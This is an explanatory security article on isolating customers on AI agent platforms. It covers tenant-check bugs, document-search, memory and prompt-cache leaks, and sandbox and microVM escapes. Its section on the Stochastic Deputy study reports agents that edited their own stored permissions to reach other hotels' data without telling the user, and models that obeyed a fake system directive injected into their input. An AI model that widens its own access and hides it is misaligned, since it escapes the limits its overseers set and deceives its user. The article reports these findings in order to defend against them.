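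That last request is harder to meet when an AI assistant has made the query, because the assistant may already have included another customer's task in a summary without indicating where it came from. Neely therefore advised customers to review the assistants' summaries and answers as well as the access logs. Asana later separated the access tokens for this server from those for its general programming interface, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. This is sensible, but it would not have prevented the bug, because the users involved held their own legitimate tokens.

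Writer, an AI platform for large companies, lets people build agents and preview them in a browser. The security company Sand Security found that a preview could receive the *session cookie* of the person who opened it. A browser stores this small piece of data after sign-in and sends it with every later request to identify the user, so anyone who has the cookie can act as that user. An attacker could build a preview, send the link to an employee of another company, and take over that person's account when they clicked it.

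Sand Security disclosed the flaw in July 2026 under the name WriteOut, and Writer has fixed it. According to The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security*, a stolen account would have given an attacker access to private chats, documents, agent configurations, connectors and the credentials for language models. Sand Security's claim that an outsider could take over any organisation on Writer "with nothing more than a link" is somewhat broad, because somebody in the organisation had to open the link, and control of the whole organisation depended on that person's role. At a large company, however, an attacker could have tried many employees and several administrators.

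Even flawless permission checks on Writer's documents would not have stopped this attack, because the request came with the victim's genuine cookie. A stolen password gets past such checks in the same way.

### What closes the gap

Switchyard's server should take the tenant from the signed-in session and never from the request, because a tenant identifier in a request is an unverified claim. But a bookkeeper who works for both A and B has to choose between them. Her request can carry that choice if the server checks it against her recorded memberships before acting on it. PraisonAI did this check correctly. Azure SRE Agent needed a similar check, comparing the caller's tenant with the tenant that owned the agent.

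The server must then check every object against that tenant. Searching for a document by both its identifier and its tenant is safer than fetching it first and comparing its owner afterwards, because a developer can forget the comparison. When the accountant requests B's CV, the server searches for a document with that identifier belonging to A and finds nothing. It gives him the same reply as for a document that doesn't exist, so he can't learn that the CV is there. Some databases can add the tenant condition to every query automatically, a feature called row-level security.

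Checking only the tenant is not enough when one tenant contains people who should not see each other's files, as the reused file identifiers on Dify showed. Switchyard should also record which user or conversation each upload belongs to and check that. It should attach the check to the file itself, so that previews, downloads and message attachments all go through it. Dify's signed links protected one route to a file well, but the other routes didn't use them.

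Internal services need their own permission checks. Dify's plugin service relied on the public server to check everything, so a mistake in the public server left the plugin service unprotected too. On Switchyard, the public server should accept only values that have the exact form of an icon name, and it should build the internal address from fixed parts. The internal service should also confirm which component is calling and which signed-in tenant the request is for. This takes more work than relying on a shared private network, but it limits the damage when a public operation has an undiscovered flaw.

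*Deny by default* means that an operation without a permission rule refuses everyone. If a developer at Switchyard adds a feature and forgets to state who may use it, the feature fails in the first test, and she notices. If access were allowed by default, the feature would work for everyone, including strangers. Denying by default catches oversights like the icon operation on Dify, which answered callers who had not signed in.

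Denying requests by default doesn't catch operations whose access rules are incomplete. The trace settings required only a developer account, and PraisonAI required only workspace membership, so both would have passed an automatic test for operations with no rule. To catch such flaws, Switchyard needs the same default in its data layer, so that a query without a tenant returns no rows. It also needs a test in which two accounts in different tenants request each other's objects through every operation. The test should pass only if every request is refused.

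WriteOut needs its own fix. Switchyard should serve anything that users build, including previews of their agents, from a separate web *origin*. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, and browsers prevent a page on one origin from reading pages on another. However, a site can issue a cookie that the browser sends to every subdomain of its main address, so moving previews to a subdomain may not be enough. It is safer to put previews on a different registered domain where nobody ever signs in, because the browser then has no session cookie to send.

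This protection can fail if Switchyard's own relay passes requests on to the preview without first removing any credentials. Hiding a cookie from scripts on the page, a common precaution, doesn't help if the request carries the cookie to a server that runs the attacker's code.

The table matches the cases with these defences. The entry for Asana rests on Neely's reading of the bug.

| Case | What the platform failed to check | Defence that would have stopped it |
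|---|---|---|
| Dify, trace settings | Whether the application belonged to the caller's tenant | Ownership check on the application before any change |
| Dify, plugin service | Whether the caller had signed in, and whether a file name was only a file name | Deny by default for the icon operation; strict input checks and a second check inside the service for both operations |
| Dify, document preview | Whether the document belonged to the caller's tenant | Ownership check on the document |
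| Dify, reused file identifier | Whether the file belonged to the sender | Ownership check down to the individual user |
| PraisonAI | Whether the object was in the workspace that the request named | Search by identifier and workspace together |
| Azure SRE Agent | Whether the caller belonged to the agent's tenant | Tenant taken from the caller's verified sign-in and compared with the agent's owner |
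| Asana | Probably whose tasks and projects the user was reading | Ownership check on every task and project |
| Writer | Whether a preview should receive the visitor's session cookie | Separate web origin, on a domain without sign-in |

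## Can shared memory, document search and caches leak one customer's content to another?

Switchyard can check who owns a document when a request names it. But when an employee of Tenant A asks her agent what a senior auditor earns, her request names no document, and the model reads whatever passages Switchyard's search returns. If the search covers every tenant's files, the best answer may come from a CV that a recruiter at Tenant B uploaded.

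### Why the closest match may belong to someone else

Many agent platforms find documents by *similarity search*. When a customer uploads a file, the platform cuts it into passages and uses an *embedding model* to convert each one into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The platform converts a question the same way and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.

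Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question about auditors becomes (0.8, 0.6), one of A's payroll notes becomes (0.28, 0.96), and one of B's CVs, which mentions an auditor's expected salary, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length one, so multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity. The payroll note scores 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80, and the CV scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the CV ranks first. The calculation does not include who owns each document, and a better embedding model would not help, because the CV is the closer match.

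*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) formally defines a secure search as one that returns passage *d* to user *u* for question *q* only if relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit, where θ is a minimum score and P is the access policy. Ordinary search, whether by meaning or by keyword, tests only relevance.

Their design adds the other test on the server. At upload, the server labels every passage with its owner. When a question arrives, it checks that the user may search the collection, then filters the passages and puts only those that pass into the model's context. All tenants can then share one model. The design treats that model as untrusted because it may repeat anything it has read, so the filter has to run before the model sees the text. The server also runs the agent loop, because a customer who controlled the loop could call an unfiltered search.

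Arceo and Narsing tested whether document search leaks content between tenants. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some deliberate overlap in topics, then asked 300 questions as one tenant about another's documents. Without access control, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, which leaked in 62 to 80 per cent of cases without access control and never with it. The plain questions leaked more often than the injections, so prompt injection gave an attacker no advantage in this test.

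The questions targeted other tenants' documents and the collection was tiny, so the 98 per cent does not estimate how often real services leak. In a separate benchmark with artificial vectors, 52 per cent of unfiltered queries leaked. The zero leakage rate with the filter should carry over better, because it depends on how the filter works and not on how the model behaves. It assumes that sign-in identifies the right tenant and that the owner labels are correct, and the experiment used a mock sign-in service.

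The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the sign-in server took about 14 of these, looking up the tenant's store took 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. Users would not notice this delay, because the model took three to seven seconds to answer through a commercial service. Moving the agent loop to the server added much more time, roughly three seconds per question, but a hosted platform runs the loop on its own servers anyway.

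### Filtering after the search, during it, or not at all

The simplest approach is to filter after the search. Switchyard fetches the 25 closest passages, discards those that belong to other tenants and keeps the best five of the rest. This is secure and works well enough with two tenants. With a thousand, all 25 passages may belong to other tenants, so A's employee gets no answer even though her ledgers contain a good one.

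Arceo and Narsing measured how quickly this happens, using a database that could filter only after searching and fetching five times as many passages as they needed. With 100 passages in the collection, the search found all five that it should have. It found 10 per cent of them at 1,000 passages, 1 per cent at 10,000 and 0.2 per cent at 50,000. The filter took at most three milliseconds. A's employee may also infer from an unusually short list of results that other tenants hold closer matches, which is itself a small leak.

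The database can avoid both problems by applying the ownership condition while it searches for neighbours, so that all 25 candidates belong to A. Engineers call this *predicate pushdown*. Arceo and Narsing recommend it for production because result quality then doesn't depend on how much other tenants have stored. Switchyard should test this on its own database with realistic data, because some databases filter an approximate index only after scanning it, which brings back the empty answers.

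A separate index for each tenant applies the silo model to search. Searches then need no tenant filter, though Switchyard still has to open the right index. Arceo and Narsing reject duplicating the whole stack for every tenant as too expensive. But separate indexes cost far less than separate models, and they make sense for a tenant with unusually sensitive files.

### Memory that outlives its permission

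An agent's memory adds a problem that uploaded files don't have, because the agent itself writes the text. Suppose Switchyard kept one memory for the whole service. If A's agent saved a note there about a client's late payments, B's agent could later retrieve it. An ownership filter would not stop this, because the note would be labeled as shared. Agents should therefore write only to their own tenant's store, and any common store of reference material should be read-only to them.

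A conversation is also a kind of memory. If A's employee loses access to the payroll on Tuesday, the passages her agent retrieved on Monday are still in the conversation on Wednesday. Arceo and Narsing call this context accumulation and recommend checking permissions at every turn, although their experiments covered only search.

A platform can also delete a session's content when the session ends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, and also give each department of a company its own model instance and document database. They report that no prompt got one department's data out of another's model, but not how many prompts they tried.

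The article does count attacks on the surrounding systems. Attackers got into a department's database through weak or leaked credentials in 2 of 35 attempts, or 6 per cent. In a shared logging system, 2 of 20 log entries, or 10 per cent, exposed another department's content. The article combines these 55 tests into a 92 per cent success rate for the defence, but the samples are too small to give a reliable rate. Even if the 20 log entries were a random sample, the true leak rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. The useful finding is that the logs leaked even though every department had its own model.

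Deletion worked in 76.75 per cent of cases on average, over 72 tests. That average is hard to interpret because it weights four kinds of failure equally, although two of them account for 60 of the tests. In those 60, files remained on the user's device in 3 of 30 runs, when the program crashed during deletion, and on the server in 4 of 30, mostly because of network faults or a crash. Crashes and network faults are ordinary events, so Switchyard would need to retry each failed deletion until it succeeded, and keep the ownership filter for any files that remained.

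### Why the model should not choose the tenant

Agents also get data by calling tools, such as one that lists unpaid invoices. Many of these tools have a tenant field that the caller fills in, and the server checks that the user belongs to that tenant. On a website, the bookkeeper who works for both A and B chooses the firm herself, but with an agent, the model fills in the field, and a hostile invoice in A's mailbox can influence what it enters. If the model enters B, the check succeeds because the bookkeeper is allowed to see B's records.

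Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe this as a confused deputy whose choices are partly random and which receives its instructions and data through the same channel. A single successful injection can then reach everything the user is allowed to see in every tenant, however narrow the task. They propose removing the tenant field from the tool's inputs. The invoice tool accepts dates and a status but no tenant, so the model cannot request B's invoices. The server instead reads the tenant from a credential signed by the sign-in service. This extends the usual rule of taking the tenant from the session to cover an agent's tools.

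They tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations, using tasks from hotel management, their company's business. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one. Some requests gave an ordinary business reason for wanting another hotel's figures. When the tool had a tenant field with a correct check, the models entered the other hotel in that field in 26 of 41 such trials, and the server supplied the data all 26 times. When the tool had no such field, it did not return another hotel's data in any of 56 trials.

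In 12 of those 56 trials, however, the agent got the data by changing its own scope, which the experiment stored where the agent could edit it. The agents did not tell the user they had done this. Removing the field therefore doesn't protect the data if the agent can edit its own permissions. The company's live system uses signed credentials instead, and it refused all seven of the researchers' attempts with missing, altered or forged credentials.

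They also kept the field and told the model never to retrieve another hotel's data. This worked in all 33 trials, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. How well the instruction works also depends on the model. One older GPT configuration and one Gemini configuration each obeyed a fake system directive in all 18 of their trials, while three newer GPT configurations refused in all 15 of theirs. A platform that relied on the instruction could therefore become less safe by changing models.

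The formal guarantee in *The Stochastic Deputy* only confines an agent to the tenants that its user may see, which for the bookkeeper means both A and B. Switchyard should go further and limit each session's credential to one firm, so that she has to start another session to work for the other.

### What a database can enforce

The server still has to apply the tenant to every query, and row-level security leaves that job to the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a rule for Switchyard's invoices could look like this:

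```
CREATE POLICY one_tenant ON invoices
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

Once an administrator has turned the feature on for the table, Switchyard verifies the employee's sign-in and then sets `app.tenant` to A. If the table holds 40 of A's invoices and 60 of B's, a query for all invoices returns only A's 40, even if the developer forgot to filter by tenant. If Switchyard never sets the value, the query fails.

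PostgreSQL never applies the rule to administrators and, by default, does not apply it to the account that owns the table, so Switchyard has to connect through an ordinary account. Code that can run its own SQL on the connection can also change the setting, so an agent that writes database queries should not use this connection. Microsoft's SQL Server can lock the equivalent value for as long as the connection lasts.

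A rule on one table also doesn't protect the other tables that a query combines with it. Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the links between tables in their own database connected one tenant's data to another's at least once. In the worst case, 15.72 per cent of rows did so, because a returning guest's booking at one hotel pointed to a record that another hotel had created. Every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Each table that holds customers' data therefore needs its own rule. These rules also hide rows without an owner, as happened to more than three quarters of the rows in one busy table. That is safe, but totals that an agent calculates from the table will be wrong.

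The rule can also be slow, which gives engineers a reason to remove it. For a user with one tenant, the database looks up that tenant in an index, a sorted list that saves it from reading the whole table. For a manager with three hotels, the rule must test whether each row's tenant is on her list. The obvious ways to write this test pass the tenant column through a function, which prevents the database from jumping to the right part of the index. Baig and colleagues measured a median of 5,781 milliseconds for such a query. When they turned the list into a small temporary table and matched it against the data, the same query took 101 milliseconds. The improvement depends on an index for the tenant column, which about a fifth of their tables lacked.

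The last gap comes from reusing connections. Many services keep a pool of open connections to avoid the delay of opening new ones, which took 638 milliseconds in Baig and colleagues' set-up, partly because of a slow network path. If a connection still carries A's setting when it serves B's next request, B reads A's rows, even though the SQL is correct and the log shows nothing unusual. Baig and colleagues gave up pooling for this reason, then reconsidered when they saw the delay. A service can keep its pool if it resets the tenant every time it hands out a connection, or makes the setting expire with each transaction.

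In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library caused ChatGPT to leak data between users. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply could remain on a shared connection to a cache, and the next user's request could receive it. Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and estimated that other people might have been able to see some payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. It fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

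### How a faster answer can reveal someone else's prompt

The cache in that incident held customers' data and returned it to the wrong people. A *prompt cache* holds only a model's intermediate calculations, but it can reveal information even when every reply goes to the right person. A model has to process the whole prompt before it starts its answer. The results for each model token depend only on that token and those before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 model tokens need identical work for that part. Providers keep the results for between about five minutes and 24 hours and reuse them, so the answer starts sooner and the input costs less. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI discounted cached input by 90 per cent in late 2025.

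Suppose A and B share such a cache. If B has recently sent a long prompt and A sends one with the same beginning, A's answer starts sooner than usual, and A can infer that somebody else sent that text. Some providers also state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, so A doesn't need to time the response. A doesn't learn who sent the text, but a competitor who has obtained what looks like B's confidential screening instructions could confirm that somebody is using them.

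Gu, Li and colleagues (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent long random prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95 per cent from another, and compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, for an embedding model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

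Most providers now limit a cache to one customer, but they define "customer" differently. The scopes below come from researchers' reports of the providers' documentation, and the most recent are from *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

| Provider | Who shares a cache | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation | Sun and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Anthropic, used directly | One workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | Sun and colleagues, August 2026 |
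| Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | One organisation | Sun and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Groq and Fireworks | One organisation | Fahey, tests of late 2025 |
| DeepSeek | One user | Gu and colleagues, tests of late 2024 |

These limits don't protect Switchyard's tenants from each other, because A and B share Switchyard's account with the model provider and therefore its cache. Fahey found the same kind of account sharing at OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many providers' models. When he called OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, he found no cache sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter's own accounts, one customer's requests hit cache entries created by another's in every Groq test he could measure and 4.8 per cent of the OpenAI ones. Response times showed the same sharing at Fireworks. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider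 keys.

Sun and colleagues found the same cause in five open-source gateways. By default, none gave each customer a separate provider credential. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways exposed cached prompts between them, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sun and colleagues also examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026. Accounts shared caches for 12 of the models. For one other model, caches stayed separate on the only path they tested. The remaining 15 gave no clear result or were not tested.

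Reading a stranger's prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. *Governing the KV Cache (2026)* reports that three published attacks reconstructed prompts with complete success, but only in laboratory settings. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct prompts on live services, because one wrong guess spoils all that follow and the attacker's own guesses enter the cache. Sun and colleagues came closer, recovering eight consecutive words on one commercial route, but they had planted the words themselves and chose each from a list of four. The experiment took 258 requests, and they calculate that a list of 2,048 words would require about 98,000.

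The risk is therefore greatest for short secrets inside a known template, such as a name on a standard form. But an unfiltered document search returns whole passages in reply to a plain question, so Switchyard should fix the search first.

### What separate caches cost

*Governing the KV Cache* identifies the underlying fault as a shared cache looking up entries by their text alone. Including the authenticated customer's identity in the lookup fixes this, because customer A's request can then no longer match customer B's entry. *Mirage* (2026) notes that customers also lose the savings from caching text they legitimately have in common.

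Researchers disagree on how large that loss is. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. That is less true of agents, which start every request with the same instructions and tool descriptions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings from three public coding agents, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens, a common minimum for caching. When they replayed 5,713 requests, complete separation made the modelled cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as high.

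Most of this is avoidable. If customers share cache entries only for the public opening text and have separate entries from the first private word onwards, the modelled cost rises by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. Switchyard would have to decide which text is public and treat anything that depends on the user, including retrieved passages and memory, as private. It would also have to align the split with the blocks the provider uses to count cached text, or a few private words would end up in a shared block.

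Switchyard can build this if it runs its own models, because vLLM, a common open-source program for serving them, accepts a separate value for each customer in its cache lookups. It has fewer options through a commercial provider. Sun and colleagues found no provider that offered its customers such a value as a security guarantee. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a platform with a thousand tenants can't give one to each, and OpenAI doesn't sell extra organisations through self-service. Switchyard could reserve workspaces for its most sensitive tenants and let others use their own provider keys.

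Some researchers have proposed keeping one shared cache and hiding its effects, for instance by delaying fast answers. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show why this fails. When the model server skips work for one request, every request queued behind it also finishes earlier. An attacker can therefore learn of a cache match from the timing of their other requests, even if the provider perfectly disguises the request that matched.

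They measure the leak as an *advantage*: the probability that the attacker guesses "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability when it isn't. An attacker guessing at random scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1. On a single server running at up to half its capacity, one attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Reducing that to 0.1 required random delays roughly ten times as long as the time the cache saved, or up to 4.9 seconds on every response. With several servers behind a router, the attacker could detect only longer texts. The researchers ran these tests on their own machines, not on any commercial service.

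Their mathematical result applies more widely. If ε is the advantage a provider will allow, a customer's benefit from text that *k* other accounts wrote is at most on the order of *k* × ε. If ε is zero, customers gain nothing from one another's text, and only the provider keeps the saving. So a provider can't both give customers faster answers from a shared cache and promise that the cache reveals nothing.

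Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache key for each group that must be kept separate, set by whichever system can distinguish the groups. The model provider can't tell A from B, so Switchyard has to send a different key for each. If A also wants to keep its partners' prompts separate from its trainees', Switchyard needs to let A define those groups.

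## How strongly does a sandbox separate one customer's code from another's?

Switchyard can test and correct the code that filters its searches because it wrote that code, but a sandbox has to hold code that Switchyard has never seen. Tenant A's invoice script and Tenant B's CV parser may run at the same time on one physical machine, the *host*, and either could be hostile. In the simplest arrangements, both scripts share the host's *kernel*, the core of its operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. Programs access these through *system calls*, of which Linux has more than 300. A bug in any call that a hostile script can make may give it control of the host and every other sandbox on it.

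### From a restricted process to a microVM

The weakest sandbox is an ordinary process with restrictions. Switchyard runs the script under an account with few rights and gives the kernel a list of system calls to refuse. To escape, an attacker needs only one bug in a call that the list still permits, or one omission in the rules. Strict lists also break software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper on AWS's microVM software, cites a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224 different system calls, whereas a trivial program needs 15. An agent that installs packages and runs whatever code the model writes is closer to the Ubuntu case.

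A container gives the script a private view of the system, with its own files, process list and network, and caps its use of memory and processor time. But the script still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. To escape the container, an attacker needs a bug in that kernel or in the privileged program that builds the container. On Linux that program is usually runc, the default in Docker and Kubernetes, the standard tools for running containers.

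Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that carries out Linux system calls itself. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that it offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 of the host's. Those 55 exclude the calls that open files and network sockets, two common routes of attack, so a separate helper process opens files for the Sentry. To break out to the host, an attacker has to take over the Sentry, which is itself tightly restricted, and then find a bug in the host's kernel that those 55 calls can reach.

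A microVM has its own Linux kernel running on virtual hardware, and the processor helps enforce the separation. If B's parser takes over that kernel, it controls only its own microVM. To reach the host, it must break the *virtual machine monitor*, the program that emulates a disk and a network card, or the host kernel's code for running virtual machines and carrying their traffic. AWS kept its monitor, Firecracker, small for this reason, at about 50,000 lines of code compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose monitor. A companion program, the *jailer*, limits Firecracker to 24 system calls in case an attacker takes it over.

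Young and colleagues measured the cost of containers and gVisor, and Agache and colleagues that of Firecracker.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Milliseconds | Almost none |
| Container built by runc | 1.01 seconds to create and remove | Little |
| gVisor | 1.12 to 1.18 seconds to create and remove | 15 MB by design |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 milliseconds to boot | Under 5 MB; about 3 MB measured |

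The startup times in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that a microVM starts eight times faster than a container. Young and colleagues timed the whole life of an empty container under Docker, while Agache and colleagues timed a microVM only until its kernel started its first program. The 3 MB covers only the monitor, and the microVM's own kernel also uses part of the memory that the customer pays for. Still, QEMU used about 131 MB for the same job, so the monitors for a thousand sandboxes would use about 131 GB with QEMU and 3 GB with Firecracker.

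gVisor adds most of its overhead while the program runs. In the 2019 tests, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. Importing Python libraries usually took two to four times as long, which matters because agents write a lot of Python. Keeping the libraries in gVisor's internal file system cut import times by 40 to 70 per cent. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the overhead now depends heavily on how gVisor intercepts system calls, and the method that uses hardware virtualisation runs poorly inside another virtual machine. A platform on rented virtual machines should therefore measure its own workload first.

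This overhead is small enough that a platform has little excuse for separating different customers' code with containers alone. AWS never did so in Lambda, its service for running short programs. The first version of Lambda separated each customer's own programs with containers and separated customers from one another with full virtual machines.

### How containers fail

Azurescape, which the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed in September 2021, was an early case of one customer being able to take over others' containers on a major cloud. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances ran many customers' containers on shared clusters, with a separate virtual machine for each customer. The service used a 2016 version of runc with a publicly known flaw, which let the researcher Yuval Avrahami break out of his own container. The breakout alone didn't expose other customers' data, because his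 virtual machine served only him. But the cluster's management system was sending that machine a credential with rights over the whole cluster, which he could have used to run commands in other customers' containers. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no sign of misuse. Because the credential sent to the host is what exposed other customers, Switchyard's hosts should hold nothing that gives access to another host.

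Four years later, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three more flaws in runc, all with a common cause. While building a container, runc handles files that a hostile container can change at the same time. If an attacker replaced one of those files with a link, runc followed the link with its own high privileges and could write to kernel settings that no container should touch. The attacker could then take over the host or crash it. Runc's maintainers had publicly discussed this kind of attack as future work, but the reports arrived before they had finished a thorough defence.

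runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed all three flaws. AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux systems that limit what each program may touch, do not stop the worst variant, because runc makes the harmful write itself. Reducing privileges helps more. Two of the attacks fail if the container's administrator account maps to an unprivileged account on the host, and running runc without administrator rights blocks most of the third. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without that mapping insecure by design, so they don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

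The three flaws scored 7.3 out of 10, but Sarai calculated the scores for runc alone and expects much higher scores for systems such as Kubernetes. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warns in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker who escapes could control every container on the machine and perhaps the whole cluster. The attacks require a container with a custom configuration, so a platform that ran only its own images was much less exposed than one that let customers supply or build theirs.

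Containers that use graphics processors (GPUs) depend on another privileged helper, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects them to the host's GPUs. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the cloud-security company Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw in the toolkit rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. A setup step ran on the host with full privileges but inherited settings from the customer's image that could control what code it loaded. A malicious customer of a shared GPU service could have used this to take over the host and read other customers' data and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 and gave operators who couldn't update at once a way to switch off the faulty step. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit a year earlier, and concluded that containers should never be the only barrier between customers.

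A platform with GPU sandboxes can't always follow that advice easily, since the version of Firecracker described in the 2020 paper did not support GPUs. But most agents don't need a GPU in their sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. Switchyard can avoid this class of flaw by not offering GPUs in its sandboxes.

In 2026, researchers found several flaws in the Linux kernel that patching runc doesn't fix. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* names Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, and reports the security company Depthfirst's warning that an attacker in one container can use such bugs to control the host. Copy Fail was in a kernel module for encryption. AWS (2026) listed seven Amazon Linux kernel versions that needed a fix for it, and told some customers to restart their applications to get the fix. Depthfirst also counted 5,976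 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That count overstates the danger, because the kernel's maintainers give a catalogue number to almost any bug that might affect security, but a container still needs protection from every serious one.

The tools around the container had new flaws too. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* describes five flaws in containerd, a program that manages containers on a host. One let a specially made image use up the program's memory, which stopped every container on the machine. The attacker gets no data from this, but on Switchyard one customer could have interrupted everyone else's work. The containerd project has fixed all five.

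### How outsiders got out of a microVM

AWS, Vercel and Perplexity all say that they run agents' code in microVMs. Anthropic describes its sandboxes as containers, which doesn't settle how strong they are. Young and colleagues noted that people had begun to use "container" for any fast sandbox, including those built on virtual machines. Asking a vendor which kernel receives the customer's system calls is more informative.

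ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel, a cloud company, describing each of its sandboxes as a Firecracker microVM with a container inside, where the microVM is the security boundary. Vercel (2026) tested this design publicly by offering up to $1 million in rewards between 18 August and 1 September 2026, with a maximum of $50,000 for any flaw that let someone read or change another customer's data. Paulos Yibelo, a security researcher, won the maximum.

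According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, his flaw, PwnEscape, was in the host kernel's code for handling network traffic from virtual machines, not in Firecracker or the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The kernel checked a packet's header, but a later step that the sender could influence then altered that header. Agache and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that Firecracker's users have to trust more than its own 50,000 lines of code, because it relies on Linux for networking and disk access.

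What an attacker can do with PwnEscape depends on the set-up. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that Yibelo read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet on Vercel's live service. Yibelo later took full control of a host, but in that demonstration he ran Firecracker with administrator rights and without its jailer, which AWS advises against. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) quotes the bounty notice as covering complete access to other tenants, but the published details of the live test support the memory leak and not a complete takeover. AWS said that its own services were not affected.

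The faulty code dated from 2008. No change inside a microVM can fix it, so operators have to update the host's kernel and restart the machine. Yibelo's team used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reasoning and spent less than $700 on it. That figure excludes the researchers' own time, but it suggests that Switchyard shouldn't count on escapes being too expensive for an ordinary criminal.

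Another escape, Januscape, affected KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. According to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, most systems never use the faulty code, but running one virtual machine inside another activates it. A patch is available. Platforms can also reduce the risk by running microVMs directly on physical machines, as AWS does for Lambda, and by not letting customers start virtual machines inside their sandboxes.

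Design choices made years earlier can limit such flaws. Kata Containers, which runs each container in a virtual machine, had a flaw in a host program that shared files with the sandbox. According to OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера*, a program with administrator rights in the container could create links in the host's file system and then run its own code on the host. Version 3.31.0 fixed the flaw. Firecracker gives the microVM a plain virtual disk instead of sharing the host's files, because Agache and colleagues judged file-sharing code too large and complex to expose to sandboxed code.

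Firecracker has also had flaws. In April 2026, AWS (2026) disclosed one, reported by Anthropic, in an optional, faster way of connecting virtual devices. It did not affect operators who kept the default. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes another flaw, in the jailer, that could have let an attacker overwrite files on the host. The jailer is still worth using because it is a second barrier, which an attacker normally reaches only after getting past Firecracker.

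MicroVMs are clearly stronger than containers, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't support treating them as unbreakable. Switchyard should use them with the jailer on, update its hosts within days of a serious flaw, and give its most sensitive tenants dedicated machines.

### Rogue Agent: several agents in one environment

An attacker who shares a sandbox with the victim doesn't have to escape it to reach them. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes such a case in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add their own Python code to an agent through a feature called Code Blocks, and Google runs that code on its own machines. Google Cloud customers organise their work into projects, and all the agents with Code Blocks in one project shared a single execution environment.

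That environment contained a file with the program that ran every Code Block, and the developers' code had permission to change it. Someone who could edit one agent could therefore replace the program and control how it ran code for the other agents in the project. The replacement could read whole conversations and make a chatbot reply with text the attacker chose, such as a fake request to sign in again. Google's logs didn't record the change, and customers had no access to the environment, so they couldn't have found it by checking their own settings.

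The attacker needed only permission to edit one agent's instructions. A company might give that permission to a contractor who maintains a small chatbot for opening hours, without realising that it also gave access to the chatbot that handles payments. The Hacker News (2026) points out that, unlike many recent flaws in AI products, this one did not involve fooling the model. Better resistance to prompt injection would therefore not have prevented the attack.

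Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Google told Axios that it knew of no customer whose data had been compromised and that customers didn't need to act (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis still advises customers to review past changes to their agents, which seems sensible because the logs would have shown little.

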